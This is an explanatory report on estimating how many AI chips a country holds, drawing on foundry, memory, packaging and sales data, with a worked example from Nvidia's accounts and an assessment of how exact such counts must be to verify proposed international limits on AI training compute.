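# Counting a country's AI chips from production and supply-chain data

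## How AI chips are made and why states would count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the enormous volumes of simple arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Well-known examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the Ascend processors of the Chinese company Huawei. Because the chips differ greatly in speed, analysts add them together in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

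The number of those chips in any one country is much less certain, because there is no public register. Anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from evidence of the chips' path from factory to data centre, such as company accounts, factory capacity, customs entries and serial numbers. Officials who enforce export controls want to know how many chips have reached a country despite the rules. People who draft international agreements on AI want a way for the other parties to check the number of chips a state declares.

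### From design to data centre

Nvidia and most of its rivals design chips and pay other companies to make them. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents (H100e), about 65.5 per cent of the total for the leading designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. A designer's files list how much silicon and memory each unit contains and what the designer ordered from each supplier. The main specifications usually become public once the product is on sale, but the orders stay private.

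The design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Machines there print the circuits in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. The factory later cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and an AI chip contains one or more of them. TSMC, of Taiwan, had 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those figures cover every kind of chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the capacity for the most advanced processes, which have the trade names 5 and 3 nanometres. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on for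 this work.

TSMC knows how many wafers it has finished for each customer, but it publishes only its quarterly revenue from each process. Epoch AI converts that revenue into wafers using an assumed price, such as $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, and estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 of these in the last quarter of 2025. The number of AI chips is hard to infer from this estimate because most advanced wafers are used for other kinds of chips. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic output in 2025.

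Technicians then test the dies and saw the wafer apart, which takes one to four weeks. A wafer gives dozens of usable AI dies, and the exact number depends on the size of the die and on the yield, the share of dies that work. The test results show the exact yield, but the foundry and its customer guard them closely, so anyone estimating from outside has to assume a figure.

A separate industry makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor die and feeds it data at high speed. Only three companies have a significant share of the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent, Samsung's at 33 per cent and Micron's at 18 per cent, after rounding. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent, so an estimate based on the previous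 year's shares can be badly wrong.

The memory makers know what they shipped to whom, but they do not consistently publish their HBM revenue. Customs data can help fill this gap. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, described how the investment bank Bernstein estimated sales for the third quarter of 2026 from South Korean export statistics. The two Korean companies operate in different provinces, so Bernstein could assign exports from South Chungcheong to Samsung and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK Hynix. It estimated sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. The statistics also show destinations, with 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports in September going to Malaysia. Converting dollars or kilograms into a number of memory stacks takes further assumptions. Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as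 SK Hynix's, for example, but Kwon cautions that this does not mean Samsung's price was four times as high.

Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory in one unit. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and virtually all high-end AI chips go through it. Packaging, final assembly and testing take around eight weeks, and a failure can destroy both the dies and the memory. Packaging is the most informative point in the factory for counting AI chips, because few other products pass through it. The same four designers that used 12 per cent of advanced logic took over 90 per cent of both CoWoS capacity and HBM, by value. TSMC's production log would come close to a direct count of the world's new AI chips. But TSMC does not publish even its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry reports, which put it at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up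 from 13,000 to 16,000 two years earlier.

Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers. An H100 server commonly holds eight chips, while Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 is a full rack that holds 72. The assembler's records can link each chip's serial number to that of its server. The exporter files a customs declaration when the server crosses a border, but customs categories cover computers in general, so the form may not show how many AI chips are inside.

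The chips are then sold, and sales are the stage with the best public records. Nvidia and AMD report their revenue every quarter. Exact unit numbers are rare, though Epoch AI credits Nvidia with the most informative disclosures. A chip is sold roughly ten weeks after its wafer leaves the foundry, and some chips wait much longer. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s, a successor to the H100, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. A count of factory output would include these unsold chips, which sales figures miss. Google and Amazon deploy their own chips in their own data centres, so there is no record of an outside sale for much of their output.

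Finally, the buyer installs the servers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI had tracked by the end of 2025. These companies run data centres in many countries, so knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. The companies' asset registers and maintenance logs show where the chips are, but these records are private. Installation takes time, and if it lags sales by one quarter, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

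The records therefore have complementary weaknesses. Near the start of the supply chain, a handful of companies could together account for nearly all production, but their wafer logs don't show which country a chip will end up in. By the time a chip's location is settled, many different owners hold the records, and some may have reasons not to disclose them.

### Why agreements on AI would rest on chip counts

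Many proposals for international limits on AI restrict the amount of computation developers may use to train a model. Software and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a developer needs thousands of them for leading work. An upper bound on the number of chips a state could be hiding therefore gives an upper bound on the computation it could be doing in secret.

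*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach that limit. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 of them, worth some $50 million at 2025 prices, would need about a week. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden cluster that could break the rule within days may therefore be too small to find from outside, so chip accounting would have to reveal it.

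In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They argue that improvements in distributed training will let many scattered sites act as one, so that no single site need be conspicuous, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The second argument would weaken if a state built its own supply chain, and two Chinese companies are building up the industrial base from which one could grow. SMIC's revenue grew by 20 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, and the memory maker CXMT raised its share of the general memory market from 4 to 10 per cent in a year. However, neither figure is specific to AI chips, and CXMT does not appear among the HBM suppliers in Counterpoint Research's table.

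### What states would declare

The core of a declaration is the same across the proposals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which states report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips, and of the machines that make them. Data-centre chips would have to stay in factories, data centres, storage or disposal sites, except during time-limited transit between them. Baker offers the scheme to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could verify such an agreement, and says it is not a policy recommendation. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar sequence. Inspectors first establish where the chips are at one moment, either from a state's own report and a physical count or by watching the factories, and then keep the chips under observation.

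Under the more detailed 2025 draft treaty, each state would submit a register within 120 days of every cluster larger than 16 H100e, listing the location, type, quantity and interconnections of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. Monitoring of new chips would run from the fabrication of the processor dies and the HBM to installation. Clusters below the threshold need not be registered, so even an honest declaration would fall short of the number of chips in the country, and anyone comparing it with production data has to allow for the difference.

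Baker points out that in such systems, a chip at an undeclared site must either have been produced secretly or have left a declared site, so a verifier who monitors both the factories and the declared sites has covered every route. This holds only for chips made after monitoring begins, because the millions that already exist never had a declared site to leave. For those chips, verification depends on the baseline declaration, in which a state joining the system reports what chips it already holds and where. Short of finding hidden chips directly, the only way to check that the declaration is complete is to compare it with an independent estimate of how many chips the state should have.

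No such agreement is in force, and most current estimates exist because of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have tried to work out how many China has bought, smuggled in or made since then, largely to judge whether the restrictions work. The controls also produce data. When they left Nvidia with chips it could not sell, the company wrote down the value of that stock in its accounts, and Epoch AI uses such write-downs to correct its production figures. The evidence is therefore most plentiful for China and for American designs. A treaty would need figures of similar quality for every state that might hide chips, including the United States.

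### The stock equation

The national stock is the number of working AI chips on a state's territory at a given date. Chips that the state or its companies own or rent abroad form a separate total. The stock follows from simple bookkeeping:

**Stock = chips made in the country + chips brought in − chips sent out − chips lost**

If the count begins at a later date, it includes the stock on that date as an opening balance. Each term covers the whole period, so an error from an early year stays in the total until the affected chips are no longer in use.

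Domestic production is zero for a country with no chip industry. Taiwan's is huge, but it exports nearly all of it. China's factory owners have little reason to publish their output, so analysts have to estimate it from the factories' equipment, their memory supplies, and chips that analysts have bought and taken apart. To estimate any country's imports, analysts start with world output, which they can work out from company sales and check against limits on wafers, packaging and memory. They then use ownership and trade records to divide that output among countries. Most of what is known about exports comes from the same records. Smuggled chips need a separate estimate because the paperwork lists them in another country. Analysts estimate losses from failure rates and the age at which owners retire their machines.

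Inspectors can then compare the result with the number of chips they find. If they find fewer than the equation gives, the difference is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether it comes from hidden chips or from errors in the equation's terms.

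## Deciding what to count and how exact the count must be

The terms of the stock equation can be added only if they share a unit, a boundary and a date. Estimators must choose all three before counting, and the choice of unit or boundary alone can change a national total by a million H100e or more.

### The unit

The simplest unit is the chip itself, which inspectors can see and match to a declared serial number. But the number of chips is close to useless as a measure of what a country can do. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had suggested that China could simply join four or ten times as many weaker chips together. It describes two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each. One reaches that total with about 1.55 million chips, 300,000 of them of the latest kinds, while the other needs about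 7 million, most of them old or weak.

Counting in H100 equivalents (H100e) adjusts for differences in chip speed. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses the "dense" 8-bit rate, which is measured with the chip doing every multiplication rather than skipping zeros. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which Epoch AI defines as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online engineering reference, lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, so its total processing performance, in trillions, is about 15,800 either way. H100e and total processing performance give the same ratios between chips if each chip's speed doubles whenever the numbers halve in length.

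Neither measure accounts for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run about twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and ChinaTalk reports that developers now train newer models at 4 bits. The think tank IFP estimated that unrestricted sales of H200s to China would cut America's lead in computing power to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on how much China wanted to buy and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic. Part of that range therefore comes from assumptions about 4-bit adoption rather than the number of chips.

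The choice of unit can greatly change a total, as the H20 shows. Nvidia designed this chip for China after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data to the processor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s by April 2025 and converts these to 223,658 H100e. But it also describes the H20 as arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, the running of finished models. During inference, a chip fetches billions of stored values and does only a little arithmetic on each, so a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for memory.

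If an H20 merely equals an H100 at inference, those 1.5 million chips count as 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times their H100e value. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Revaluing the H20 alone would raise that total to about 3.1 million.

H100e undervalues the newest chips at inference too. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, but roughly 25 times its capacity on this index for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. The index also gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both contain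 the same generation of silicon, so a chip's capacity can nearly double depending on the system it is in, which a list of chips would not show. Across the market, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year and plain computing capacity 2.6 times.

An inference index would still make a poor legal unit, because its values depend on the workload and on software that keeps improving. Memory bandwidth is a fixed specification, but it overrates chips with slow processors. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, has 60 per cent of the H100's bandwidth but only 32 per cent of its arithmetic speed. H100e is the natural choice for limits on training, which the proposals state in arithmetic operations. Estimators can avoid most of the trouble by counting each chip model separately and converting at the end, so that anyone with a different question can apply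 different weights. The weights for some chips are still doubtful. ChinaTalk attributes much of the uncertainty in its figure for Chinese-made chips to the conversion factors, especially Huawei's, and considers it an open question whether those chips reach their promised speeds.

One advantage of electrical power as a unit is that outsiders can sometimes measure it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e, or 1 kilowatt each, but other sources imply different rates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Epoch AI gives Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle roughly 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts, or nearly 1.6 kilowatts each. Cooling and other equipment may account for some of the gap. At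 those rates, a 100-megawatt site could hold between 64,000 and 150,000 H100e. The work done per megawatt varies even more. Nvidia reports that, in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H100's generation did.

### What it means to hold a chip

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a company from a third. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns the chips, they are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. If Malaysia counts chips by location and China counts them by use, both national totals include these chips.

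Counting by location avoids this, because a chip is in only one place at a time. It also suits inspection, because a state can open buildings to inspectors on its own territory but usually not abroad. Use matters more for export controls, where the concern is what Chinese developers can do. ChinaTalk's headline figure for China is 2.8 million H100e, including about 1 million that Chinese companies can access abroad through the cloud. Presumably American customers can rent some of those chips too, so "held" overstates China's claim to them.

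The boundary explains much of the apparent disagreement between published figures. ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's AI computing power, while Epoch AI calculates that about 10 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China. Without the capacity abroad, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 9 per cent. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for ownership and use, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the amount a company uses from the amount it owns.

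If the count covers only chips on a state's own territory, the state could stay within its limit at home and train on rented chips elsewhere. If the host country has joined the agreement, it declares those chips and is responsible for them. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate them separately.

Chips in storage belong in the count because their owner could install them within weeks or months. Estimates based on sales already include them. Shipments also need a rule, for example that the exporting country counts a chip until the importing country records its arrival. Without such a rule, chips in transit can appear in two national totals or in none. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that no longer work, so its total is closer to the number of chips China has acquired.

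Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards, other consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of scope, and do not settle whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. They also expect consumer hardware to become more useful with training methods that need less communication between chips. An estimator has a practical reason to exclude gaming cards, because current ones use neither HBM nor advanced packaging, and the two factory measures that best isolate AI chips would miss them. Excluding such cards makes the count feasible, but assumes that they will stay marginal for large-scale training.

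### The date

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, the stock grows nearly 10 per cent a month, or 1 per cent every three and a half days. An estimate for the end of November would therefore differ from a declaration for the end of December by about 10 per cent, even if nobody was hiding anything. The growth has continued since, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

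Public sources rarely have the same cutoff date. In ChinaTalk's total, the figures for some smaller Chinese chipmakers stop around the end of June 2025, while the smuggling estimate covers all of 2025. The count also needs a starting point. ChinaTalk starts with the A100 in 2020 and leaves out anything older, which lowers the total in H100e only slightly because early chips were slow and sales were small.

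### From training limits to numbers of chips

How exact the count must be depends on the rule it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements on AI and found that only four set numerical limits on computation. The strictest is the 10²⁴ ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) set it at 10²⁷. Most of the four proposals also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, between 10²² and 10²⁵.

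Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released later that year. The strictest limit would therefore rule out training another R1, while the loosest would allow another Grok 4. Scher and colleagues defend their low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Algorithms improve each year, so the same computation yields more capability. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that any limit would have to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

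Converting operations to chips takes one assumption, the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in real training. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 does

989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10²² operations a year.

Dividing each limit by that rate gives the number of H100s that would reach it in a year, and a three-month run needs four times as many. The percentages below give those numbers as shares of a national stock of 3 million H100e, roughly ChinaTalk's total for China.

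| Limit on one training run | Proposed by | H100s to reach it in a year | H100s to reach it in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | 80 (0.003% of the stock) | 320 (0.01%) |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 800 (0.03%) | 3,200 (0.1%) |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 80,000 (2.7%) | 320,000 (11%) |

Training with 8-bit numbers would halve all of these figures. The earlier figure of sixteen H100s reaching 10²⁴ in two years is based on 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which comes to 32 chip-years instead of 80. That difference is modest compared with the thousandfold gap between the proposals.

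An error of 1 per cent on a stock of 3 million is 30,000 H100e. If a state hid that many chips and ran them as one cluster, the cluster would pass 10²⁴ operations in about a day and 10²⁵ in ten days, but it would need two years and eight months to reach 10²⁷.

Some proposals also cap processing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10¹⁹ operations per second, which equals about 5,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak, or 0.17 per cent of the same stock. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ equals about 50,000 H100s, or 1.7 per cent. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100e is about 0.0005 per cent.

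### Which rules a national count can support

Ratios between countries tolerate the most counting error. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China, proposed holding China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's. On Epoch AI's shares, 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of 14 per cent. The true Chinese figure would have to be 28 per cent lower to meet the cap. Errors that inflate both countries' totals by the same proportion cancel out. The choice of unit is a bigger risk than miscounting. Moolenaar's formula took memory and network bandwidth into account, which could add a lot to China's total, as the H20 shows. His later bill, the SCALE Act, drops the ratio and would permit exports of chips up to 110 per cent as powerful as the best that China makes at scale. Applying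 that rule does not require a national total, only knowledge of how powerful China's best chip is and whether its factories produce it in volume.

A fixed cap on a country's stock also works with a rough count, provided the negotiators leave a margin for error. If the cap is 3 million H100e and the count is accurate to within 10 per cent, a state could exceed the cap by up to 300,000 H100e without clear proof of a violation. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the state could do with the extra 300,000 H100e.

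Limits on very large training runs are at the edge of what can be enforced with a chip count. To rule out a secret year-long run of 10²⁷ operations, the estimate's error must be below 2.7 per cent, and ChinaTalk's 90 per cent interval for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, is far too wide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after a determined effort to trace owners, a figure based on an Epoch AI total measured in H100e. A million H100s working together could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in a month.

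A national count is poorly suited to enforcing limits of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, because no one can estimate millions of chips to within a few hundred. It also can't distinguish training from inference, or one large cluster from a thousand small ones. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at the sites of known chips, and on whistleblowers, power monitoring and intelligence services to find the rest. Those searchers could still use a count to estimate roughly how many chips they might be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a state trying hard might conceal a site of up to 100,000 H100e. A count accurate to 1 per cent would lower that ceiling to 30,000 H100e, still enough for about 375 runs of 10²⁴ operations a year.

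## Estimating world output from company sales

Dividing a company's revenue from AI chips by the average price it charged gives the number of chips it sold. Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip sales does this for each chip model in each quarter where possible. The revenue figures are fairly reliable because listed companies face penalties for falsifying their accounts. The prices and the mix of products are much less certain and cause most of the error.

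### From Nvidia's accounts to a chip count

Nvidia reports the revenue of its Data Center division, which sells all its mainstream AI chips but not its gaming cards or its chips for cars. Epoch AI's *Methodology* first subtracts revenue from networking equipment, the cables and switches that connect chips to each other. For February to October 2025, this reduces the division's revenue from $131.4 billion to $111.0 billion. Skipping this step would overstate the number of chips by 18 per cent. The remaining revenue, from computing, has usually made up 80 to 85 per cent of the division's total, although the figures for the year to January 2025 give 89 per cent. It still includes a little software and rented computing, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent of it as hardware.

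The next step is to split the revenue between chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial information when they present results. For example, they described the A100 as near its "tail end" by September 2023, and said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, made up nearly 70 per cent of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia's figures don't separate the H100 from the H200. The two chips differ mainly in memory, so combining them barely affects a total in H100e, but it does affect an estimate of total memory. For that estimate, Epoch AI had to model the shift from the H100 to the H200 using six public data points.

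Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, so Epoch AI takes prices from journalists and financial analysts, whose figures for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. It uses a price range for each year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the whole calculation many times with prices and other uncertain inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval.

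### One quarter worked through

In the quarter from February to April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the weakened chip it made for China. That was about 13 per cent of its computing revenue, so the total was about $35 billion. Blackwell chips made up 70 per cent of the total, or $24.5 billion, which leaves $5.9 billion for the H100 and H200. The prices below are the midpoints (geometric means) of Epoch AI's ranges.

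| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $24.5 billion | $37,200 | 658,000 | 1,660,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | $35.0 billion | | 1,292,000 | 1,950,000 |

Deducting software would lower each count by about 3 per cent.

If the assumed price is too high, the chip count will be too low, and vice versa. Epoch AI's price range for Blackwell is $33,000 to $42,000, which implies 742,000 chips at the low price and 583,000 at the high one. The difference is equivalent to 400,000 H100e, a fifth of the quarter's total. The H20's price affects total computing power far less, since its range of $10,000 to $13,000 changes the count by 106,000 chips but only 16,000 H100e.

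An error in the product mix can push the chip count and the computing-power total in opposite directions, so the two may need separate corrections. If Blackwell's true share was 65 per cent, and H100s and H200s made up the difference, Nvidia sold about 21,000 more chips than the table shows but 50,000 fewer H100e.

### Checking against Nvidia's own totals

Late in 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October, excluding China. He was counting each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the 6 million GPUs are 3 million packaged chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

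If Huang's total is right, the Blackwell estimate is 15 per cent too low. Each Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the 460,000 chips missing from the estimate come to nearly 1.2 million H100e. The estimate's 300,000 surplus Hoppers offset only a quarter of that. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed too high a price for Blackwell or assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but it does not resolve the difference.

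The closer match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a programming error that had made Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's total, so the team raised its price assumptions and ended up almost where it had started. Nvidia's total was the best figure available, so using it to set the price was sensible, but it can't then independently test the result. Blackwell is the better test, and the model missed there by 15 per cent. An error of that size across all of Nvidia's chips would be about 2 million H100e in a world total of 20 million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all chips inside China.

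### Companies that disclose less

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. It has said that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year, and Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from those two figures. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 25 to 40 per cent of the combined revenue of $3.24 billion. The estimate of AI chip revenue is therefore uncertain by a factor of 1.6, even before accounting for uncertainty about chip prices.

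Google buys its TPUs through the American chip company Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said 65 to 70 per cent of that came from custom processors rather than networking. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which became public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending from the custom processor revenue leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google.

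Nobody publishes a TPU's price, so Epoch AI estimates it from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, plus Broadcom's profit margin. The seventh-generation TPU costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60 per cent of the sale price, Google pays about $12,000. At a cost of $5,000, the price would be $10,000 with a 50 per cent margin and $14,300 with a 65 per cent margin.

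The mix of TPU generations matters even more. In January 2026, experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google switches to each new generation faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised Epoch's estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5 per cent but its estimate of their total computing power by 36 per cent.

Splitting Broadcom's revenue by customer is also getting harder. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI revenue for the third quarter of its 2026 financial year at $16.7 billion, more than it made in all of 2024. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the company began shipping OpenAI's first-generation chip that quarter, so an estimator who assigned too much of the revenue to Google would now count another designer's chips as TPUs.

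Amazon gave estimators the least information, and the early estimate of its Trainium2 chips was much too high. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025) used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two campuses Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2s. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s, so they estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", well below the bottom of that range.

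Both steps of the inference were wrong. Epoch AI now estimates that the two campuses have about 1 million chips, nearly three quarters of the total. Morgan Stanley came much closer. It used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s for 2025. You and colleagues thought that forecast was too low, but Epoch AI's revised figure for that year is 1.1 million.

For Huawei, Epoch AI has no revenue model and combines outside analysts' estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for 2025, while Bernstein projected 350,000. Epoch AI chose 600,000 because SemiAnalysis showed more of its reasoning. Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, is easier to count because it publishes its unit sales in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices, which leaves about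 110,000 AI chips, or about 29,000 H100e.

### How wide the published intervals are

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, but the width varies widely between chips. The figures below are for the third quarter of 2025 and come from the version of the dataset published in late January 2026.

| Chip | Estimated units | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
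| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 127,000 | 104,000–155,000 | 1.5 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 27,000–47,000 | 1.7 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000–36,000 | 4.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | none | – |

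Cambricon's figures have no interval either. The intervals are widest for chips that a company had just introduced or was struggling to sell, because outsiders know least about those chips' share of revenue.

Huawei's interval is as narrow as Nvidia's, so the widths can't reflect how much is known about each company. Epoch AI warns readers not to take Huawei's interval too literally. Its published interval for all Huawei chips in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Converted at the same rates, Bernstein's projection is about 390,000 H100e and the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is at most about 155,000, both below the interval. The interval covers uncertainty in the estimates from the analysts Epoch AI trusts most, but leaves out much of the chance that it trusted the wrong analysts.

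Amazon's row had no interval, but it did carry a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" the two-year total was above 2 million.

### The world total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power sold to date at more than 15 million H100e. By spring the figure was about 20 million, but it covered sales only through the end of 2025, so the difference does not represent sales made between the two estimates. Much of the increase came from adding sales that had been missing for the last quarter of 2025. The accounts Nvidia had published by January stopped on 26 October, so the late-January dataset included only 0.7 million H100e of its chips for that quarter. Voronoi's later figure for the whole quarter is nearly 3 million.

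Epoch AI first estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period included 2023, when the H100 arrived and quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. Its newer estimate, a factor of 2.5 a year, covers only the period since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

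These numbers give a rough figure for late 2026. Voronoi's shares imply total sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, companies sold another 22 million by the end of September 2026, bringing the cumulative total to about 42 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. This fits the projection, because it would be 22 per cent of the projected sales for that quarter, almost exactly Google's share at the end of 2025.

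### How the method goes wrong

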